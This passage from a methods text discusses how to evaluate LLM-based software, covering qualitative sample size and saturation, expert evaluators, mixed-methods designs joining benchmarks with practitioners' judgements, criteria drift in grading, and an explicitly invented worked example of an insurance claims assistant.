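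Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object that such experiments treat themes as already present in the data for an analyst to find. In their approach, the analyst develops themes by interpreting what people said, and a fresh reading can always produce another interpretation. They also think saturation comes early partly because of how researchers look for it. If everyone answers the same fixed questions, and the themes are broad labels such as "cleanliness of facilities", new interviews will almost certainly fit the existing list. Braun and Clarke suspect that researchers often choose a sample for practical reasons and claim saturation afterwards because journals expect it.

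Their criticism applies directly to KICoPro, since Lauer and colleagues analysed their material with a method that Braun and Clarke published in 2006. They did not claim saturation, and the method did not require them to. But the criticism is less convincing for plain faults in software. Slow replies and missing lanes exist however the analyst interprets them, so it makes sense to ask whether more participants would reveal new faults. Explaining why professionals distrust a tool they find easy to use does depend on interpretation, and more interviews could always suggest new explanations.

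A study by Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi supports this distinction. In 25 interviews, they had heard nearly every issue by the ninth. They needed 16 to 24 interviews to fully understand some of the more abstract issues, and never fully understood others. Findings on focus groups are less encouraging for KICoPro, whose participants met as one group. Guest, Namey and McKenna needed two or three groups to identify 80% of their themes.

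In *Can sample size in qualitative research be determined a priori?*, Sim, Saunders and colleagues review ways of setting a sample size in advance, including recommended numbers, which range from five to 35 for studies that build a theory from interviews. Some researchers have used the binomial reasoning behind the five-user rule to calculate how many interviews will reveal a theme. Sim and colleagues object that this treats every mention of a theme as interchangeable, even though one participant's detailed account may change the researchers' understanding in a way that ten passing remarks may not.

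Malterud, Siersma and Guassora proposed a different standard, information power, in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (2016). The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer people a study needs. They named five factors that affect information power, and each can be applied to KICoPro.

| What affects information power | When fewer people are enough | The KICoPro study |
| --- | --- | --- |
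| Aim | The question is narrow | Weak: it covered usability, diagram quality and possible uses |
| Choice of participants | They have exactly the experience in question | Fairly strong: all knew BPMN, though two seldom used it |
| Theory | Established ideas guide the study | Moderate: it drew on work about trust and the gulf of execution |
| Quality of dialogue | People speak openly and in detail | Mixed: a long discussion after two weeks of use, but recorded in notes |
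| Analysis | It examines a few people in depth | Weak: it looked for themes across the group |

By this standard, five people were few for a study with such a broad aim. They might have been enough for a study of only how professionals split long descriptions, with a researcher watching each of them do it. Braun and Clarke consider information power a useful alternative to saturation. It doesn't produce a number, and two readers could fill in the last column differently, but their disagreement would at least be about the quality of the evidence. Sim and colleagues still advise against fixing the sample beforehand by any method, which is difficult for a company that has to book participants and approve a budget.

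### What experts see and novices miss

Choosing evaluators with relevant expertise can make up for having only a few of them. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, found that usability specialists detected more problems than non-specialists, and that "double experts", who also knew the kind of interface being evaluated, detected even more. In the telephone banking system that Nielsen and Landauer included in their 1993 data, a single non-specialist found 22% of the problems on average, a usability specialist 41% and a double expert 60%.

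Those figures don't apply directly to KICoPro. The banking evaluators inspected an interface for faults, and the specialists among them were trained in how people use software. The KICoPro participants were experts in process diagrams and had no special skill in predicting what would confuse other people.

Experts also hide some problems by coping with them. A shop manager who doesn't notice a missing branch might end up with a worse diagram than a professional who had to add it, yet rate the tool higher. A trial with novices should therefore check their diagrams as well as ask for their opinions.

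Whether a finding about experts applies to novices depends on its cause. The KICoPro participants gave an average of only 2.2 out of 5 to the statement that the chatbot explained its purpose clearly, although the researchers had introduced the chatbot to them in an hour-long meeting. People with less background will probably be no clearer about its purpose. Trouble with long descriptions may not affect novices, because professionals bring large processes from their jobs, while a manager who wants to record six steps may never run into it. Success carries over least well, because if all five experts had produced good diagrams, their knowledge of BPMN might have been the reason.

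Fox suggests 5 to 10 participants per user group to find problems, and 20 to 30 per group to compare numbers. For KICoPro, that would mean at least five professional modellers and five people who know a process but not the notation, preferably from several employers.

### What five experts can refute, suggest and not establish

Five experts can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. If a supplier says that anyone who knows BPMN can get a complete diagram from a written description, one competent professional who gets an incomplete diagram proves the supplier wrong. This holds even if she works in the same office as the other four or the researchers chose her for convenience.

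Findings from a few experts can also suggest which of a product's faults are probably common. A problem that affects 5% of users has about a 0.1% chance of affecting three or more of five independently chosen users. Three of the KICoPro participants said the tool did badly on long or complex descriptions, so this problem is probably not rare among people like them, even allowing for colleagues' influence on one another. Developers have good reason to look into it before anyone runs a larger study.

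Five experts can't establish how common a problem is or show that it is absent. If three of the five report a problem, the estimated rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, even assuming independent answers. If a fault affects 45% of professionals, there is about a one in twenty chance that it affects none of five independent participants (0.55⁵ = 0.05). So a supplier who reports that five experts tried its product without complaint hasn't ruled out a fault that would trouble nearly half of its customers.

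## How can technical tests and practitioners' judgements be combined?

The supplier whose five experts had no complaints could run its product on several hundred stored cases to look for faults the experts missed. Practitioners, in turn, can often explain an unexplained drop in a benchmark score. Researchers who combine numerical and qualitative evidence call each kind a strand and have three basic designs for joining them.

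### Three designs and a table

In a convergent design, researchers collect test results and practitioners' judgements over the same period, analyse them separately and compare the findings. METR's study of code changes worked much like this, since nearly every AI-written change had both a test result and a maintainer's verdict. The drawback is that lessons from either method come too late to improve the other.

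In an explanatory sequential design, researchers collect numerical results first, then use interviews or observation to explain them. In the Oxford study of medical advice, Bean and colleagues measured how well people did, then read 30 conversations to find out what had gone wrong. This design lets researchers focus on the most surprising results, but they may miss problems that the measurements didn't cover.

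In an exploratory sequential design, researchers interview people first and then write tests based on what they say. Cognition did something similar for FrontierCode, where maintainers first decided what would stop them from merging a change, and a program then graded changes. The design is useful when nobody yet knows what good output looks like, but the tests will miss whatever the people interviewed overlook.

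Guetterman (2019), citing Fetters, Curry and Creswell's *Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs* (2013), uses the terms merging, connecting and building for the corresponding ways of joining evidence. Creswell and Inoue, in *A process for conducting mixed methods data analysis*, recommend analysing each strand separately, finding the points where they meet, and setting these out in a joint display. A joint display is usually a table in which each row has one claim about the software, the evidence on it from each strand, and the conclusion that follows from both.

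A joint display makes disagreements hard to overlook and shows which claims have evidence from only one strand. To check for missing rows, a team could use the four headings that Levinson and Feldman (2026) propose in *From Performance to Purpose*: performance, interaction, operations (such as cost and speed) and governance (such as privacy). They have not tested the list on a real evaluation.

### Why the source of the numbers matters

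Many mixed-methods evaluations combine questionnaires with interviews, so both sets of data come from the same people. In the KICoPro study, for example, the professionals' remarks help to explain their low ratings but provide little independent confirmation of them. People who misjudge the software's accuracy or the time it saves will probably make the same mistake in both the questionnaire and the interview.

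Benchmarks have different weaknesses from practitioners' judgements, such as unrepresentative tasks or a faulty answer key, so evidence of a fault is stronger when it comes from both. But the two sources are not fully independent if the same experts write the answer key and judge the software in use.

Combining a benchmark with practitioners' evidence takes more planning. Both have to cover the same version of the software and preferably some of the same cases. Otherwise, the results may differ only because somebody updated a prompt between the two evaluations, or because the practitioners had harder tasks.

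### How product teams evaluate

Product teams often find a mix of methods by trial and error. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in early 2025 and identified ten practices.

| Practice | Practitioners who described it |
| --- | --- |
| Trying the software informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Collecting users' feedback | 17 |
| Working with subject experts | 15 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
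| Turning impressions into explicit criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics they can use or explain | 14 |
| Making improvised methods reusable | 11 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Documenting methods and decisions | 6 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

Automated tests were common but seldom satisfied the people who ran them. Some practitioners used public leaderboards to choose a model, but none ran a large benchmark suite such as MMLU on a finished product. Three practitioners used LLM judges.

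A vibe check can be methodical. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters and recorded in a spreadsheet whether each reply sounded like the character. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are a necessary response to software whose output varies and often has no single right answer, so researchers should help teams improve the checks rather than replace them. The interviews show that practitioners depend on vibe checks, but not that the checks find the most important faults, because practitioners were describing their own work and nobody compared their early impressions with the problems customers later had.

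Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, found a similar mixture at Microsoft. They used an exploratory sequential design, first interviewing 26 people and then writing a survey based on the answers, so the second step was a questionnaire instead of a benchmark. They emailed 12,878 people and received 332 responses, 182 of them about software with LLM components.

About 54% of those who answered had combined subjective ratings with mechanical checks, such as counting the bullet points on a generated slide. About 51% had used LLM judges, and 30% had run automated tests on a schedule. Half reported a large gap between their test metrics and those from live use. Every team that was interviewed released new features in stages, starting with a small group, so it could withdraw a bad version before most customers saw it.

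The survey covered only one company and had a response rate under 3%, so these percentages don't show how common the practices are elsewhere. Van der Maden and colleagues misquote two of them. They write that Microsoft's teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but 76.6% is the share of respondents who reported any manual effort. They also give 36.3% as the share with proper evaluation mechanisms, when it is the share who reported that such mechanisms were missing or inconsistent.

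### Results that nobody can act on

Of the 19 practitioners, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap and give two main causes. First, people often describe an overall impression. One tester found a training chatbot patronising, but that impression could have come from its tone, its assigned persona, the length of its replies or the order of its questions. Second, even a precise score doesn't show which component is at fault.

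In another of their examples, a practitioner asked what her team would do if its software got a low score for groundedness, meaning how well its answers were supported by the documents it had found. Colleagues offered to watch for trends, but nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. A better diagnosis wouldn't help that team, because it had never agreed on a criterion or on what to do if the product failed to meet it.

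Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three strategies:

- **Plan the evaluation along with the product.** For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how it would detect that failure and what it could change in response. One practitioner linked every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed.
- **Keep a shared record of what people notice.** Some teams met for half an hour a week to update their criteria, and asked experts to explain why an output was bad instead of just marking it wrong.
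- **Change one thing at a time.** The team measures the effect of each change and notes whether it kept or reversed the change.

The strategies come from teams that seemed to be coping well and from earlier research. Nobody has tested whether other teams improve by adopting them. Testing one change at a time can also miss changes that help only when combined. For example, giving a model longer passages might help only if the prompt also tells it to quote the relevant sentence. A team considering two changes can test the old version, each change alone, and both together.

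Teams can also find a faulty component by replacing its output with a correct one. Suppose the employee assistant gives someone in Dublin the leave rules for Munich. A developer can paste in the Dublin policy and ask again. If the answer is now right, the document search was at fault; if not, the prompt or the model needs attention.

### What the research guidelines require

The guidelines for software engineering studies by Baltes and colleagues offer researchers more formal advice, separating requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). Researchers must explain why each benchmark and metric suits their study, not only that others have used it, and discuss whether it measures what they want to know. The guidelines recommend repeating runs, reporting how much the results vary, and categorising failures to see whether they are failures of the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

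Researchers are mostly advised, rather than required, to check output against human judgement when no benchmark covers the quality in question. If they do, they must define that quality and describe how they measured it. If a language model replaces people in a research task, such as labelling interview transcripts, researchers must explain whether and how the replacement is justified. Agreement among several models is not enough to justify it, since the models may share the same bias.

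The guidelines also describe a way to build a reliable answer key. Two or three experts discuss a first batch of items and write down rules for rating them. They then rate the next batch independently, measure their agreement, discuss the differences and revise the rules. The target is a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters. Once the experts have stayed above the target for two or three batches, one of them can continue alone.

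High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right. Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that raters report fewer errors in confidently worded text, and that both people and LLM judges prefer answers with references even when the references are fake. When experts and a model disagree, Baltes and colleagues suggest looking for ways to improve the prompt, the information given to the model or the definition of the quality being measured.

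### When people change their standards while grading

Even careful experts may not know exactly what they want until they have seen some output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. It presents EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes automated checks for them and keeps the checks that best match a person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners used EvalGen to evaluate a model that picked out names from tweets.

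As they graded, some participants added criteria for faults they hadn't expected, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by rejecting any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns. One sometimes marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The same written criterion could also mean different things to different people. One participant wanted the tool to leave out any company mentioned in a hashtag such as #Nike. Another wanted "Nike" included without the symbol. Both received the same automated check, which looked only for the symbol, so its results matched one participant's grades but not the other's.

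If evaluators change their criteria while grading, their early and late grades measure different things. Shankar and colleagues suggest asking evaluators to regrade earlier outputs after they change a criterion, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme. They doubt that the criteria would ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising new questions.

A standard can change without improving. Evaluators who accept lists that are mostly proper nouns might be making a sensible judgement, or they might have got used to a mediocre model. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate. They tended to judge an answer's credibility by how many sources it listed rather than by whether the sources were real.

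Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services write criteria before and after seeing three outputs. The experts wrote many of their knowledge-based criteria beforehand, such as limits on added sugar. Afterwards, they paid more attention to format and tone, partly because they were reacting to the outputs they had just seen. But the outputs also revealed real gaps in the earlier criteria. For example, one dietitian ruled out certain diets only after a model had recommended them.

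Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this drift is overfitting, where people adapt their standards to a few particular outputs. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and then review some outputs for omissions, while ordinary users contribute during usability tests the team has already planned. They have not tried the procedure in a working product team or tested whether it leads to more reliable scores.

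Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, accept that people discover their criteria as they go. Their tool, Attune, compares records with one another, proposes scoring rules and lets the user edit them. Users can also score some examples themselves, and the tool shows how closely each new set of rules matches those scores. However, users choose these examples, often because a score looked wrong, so accuracy on them doesn't show how accurate the tool is on the rest.

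Having a model clarify the criteria doesn't replace this work. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying grading instructions without human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), short examples in the instructions brought an LLM judge's grades closer to those of human graders, but letting a model expand the instructions reduced agreement by 15–20%.

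### A hypothetical claims assistant

The following example is invented, including all its figures. A home insurer wants an assistant for its claims handlers. The assistant reads the policy and the claim file, then drafts a recommendation to pay, refuse or ask for more information. A handler always makes the decision.

The evaluation team interviews ten handlers from three offices for an hour each and asks them to go through a recent difficult claim. Several say that new colleagues often miss endorsements, which are amendments to a standard policy, such as one that excludes flat roofs. Before anyone sees a draft, two senior handlers write down what makes a recommendation right, and the claims director decides that a trial can start only if the assistant is right at least 80% of the time on every type of claim.

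**Test cases.** The team picks 300 closed claims at random from the past year and adds 100 in which an endorsement affects the result. It reports the two groups separately because endorsements are far more common in the second group than in normal work. Senior handlers decide the right answer for each claim, since the original decision may have been wrong. The team sets aside half of each group for later.

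In the benchmark run on the first half, the assistant is right on 138 of the 150 ordinary claims (92%) but only 29 of the 50 with endorsements (58%).

**Observed use.** Eight handlers each use the same version on six new claims, 48 in all, while a researcher watches. The assistant overlooks the endorsement in four of the nine claims that involve endorsements. Handlers also reject 12 of the other 39 drafts, mostly because the assistant recommends a decision before all the evidence has arrived. The team then puts both strands in a joint display.

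| Claim about the assistant | Benchmark | Handlers | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It takes account of endorsements | 58% right, compared with 92% on ordinary claims | It missed the endorsement in 4 of 9 claims | Agreement: the fault is real |
| It is right on ordinary claims | 92% right | They accepted 27 of 39 drafts (69%) | Contradiction: investigate |
| It saves time | Not measured | Most thought so, but nobody timed the work without it | Unknown until a trial |

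### Resolving the contradiction

The team looks for conditions that differed between the two strands rather than averaging their results. The average of 92% and 69% is about 81%, which would just meet the director's criterion, but it describes neither the closed claims nor the new ones and would hide the reason for the difference.

The first check is whether the handlers were too strict. The senior handlers review the 12 rejected drafts, mixed with 12 accepted ones, without knowing which is which. They reject 10 of the 12 drafts that had been rejected before, so strictness explains little of the gap.

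Next, the team compares the files of closed and new claims. Closed claims contain everything that arrived before the decision, such as the plumber's report on a burst pipe, while new claims often contain only a form and two photographs. To find out whether this difference matters, the team strips the 150 ordinary test claims of every document that arrived after the first day. The senior handlers then decide the right answer for each claim again, and for many claims the right answer is now to ask for a missing document.

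On these first-day files, the assistant was right on 102 of the 150 claims (68%). The benchmark score and the handlers' judgements were therefore both accurate, but for different stages of a claim. If the score had stayed near 92%, the team would have looked for another explanation, such as an unusually hard set of claims in the observed sessions.

The senior handlers have also changed their standard, because they had not considered missing documents before. To guard against overfitting, they base the new rule on the company's claims manual rather than on which drafts they liked. They record the rule and apply it to the earlier results.

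### The fix, the regression test and the trial

Logs show that the document search missed the endorsement in 18 of the 21 endorsement claims that the assistant got wrong. When a developer pastes in the endorsement, 17 of those 18 answers become correct. The team therefore changes the search to always include endorsements, which raises the number of endorsement claims answered correctly from 29 to 43 out of 50.

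As a separate change, the team tells the assistant to list any missing documents before making a recommendation. The score on first-day files rises from 102 to 129 out of 150, but on complete files two answers become right and five become wrong. The team reads the five and finds the assistant asking for photographs that are already in the file under other names. Adding a list of the file's contents to the prompt fixes most of these cases.

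The team then runs the old version and the final version, which includes all the changes, on the claims it had set aside. The developers have had no chance to adapt their work, including the assistant's instructions, to these claims.

| Claims put away earlier | Old version right | New version right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 ordinary claims, complete files | 137 (91%) | 136 (91%) |
| The same 150 claims, first-day files | 100 (67%) | 126 (84%) |
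| 50 claims with endorsements | 30 (60%) | 41 (82%) |

The new version meets the criterion in all three rows, but with only 50 endorsement claims, its true rate on those claims could easily be below 80%. The team keeps all the cases as a regression test for later changes to the model or prompt.

A limited field trial follows, in which a random half of 40 handlers use the assistant for six weeks. Senior handlers review a sample of finished claims from both groups without knowing which handlers had the assistant, and check every refusal before the letter goes out. The trial stops if they find two wrong refusals in the same week that came from accepting a draft. With 20 handlers in each group, the trial can reliably detect only a very large average time saving, about 0.9 standard deviations. Its main purpose is to find serious errors and workflow problems, such as extra document requests that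 overload the staff who answer customers' calls.

### What it costs, and when less is enough

Before the trial, this evaluation takes about 225 hours of handlers' time, most of it spent preparing the automated part. If both senior handlers read all 400 claims at ten minutes each, the answer key takes about 133 hours. Deciding the first-day answers for the 300 ordinary claims takes another 50 hours at five minutes each. The interviews take 10 hours and the observed sessions 32.

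The method Baltes and colleagues describe could reduce the largest item. If the senior handlers reach the agreement target and maintain it over the first 120 claims, one of them can do the remaining 280 alone. That saves about 47 hours, but that handler's mistakes may go unnoticed.

A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study said that evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". The claims assistant justifies a long sequence because a wrong refusal harms a customer who never sees the software and may not know that the decision was wrong. A tool that suggests titles for internal meeting notes needs less testing, since its users see every mistake and can correct it in seconds. Evaluating it with five colleagues and twenty real examples might be enough.

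A team can also stop early. If the assistant had scored 50% on ordinary claims with complete files, the insurer would have had no reason to use eight handlers' time on it. If the interviews had shown that handlers spend most of their day on the phone rather than reading files, the insurer could have avoided paying for the answer key. When a supplier replaces the model in a product that people already use successfully, the regression test and a careful reading of every changed answer may be enough for a staged release, provided that the interface, the users and their work have stayed the same.
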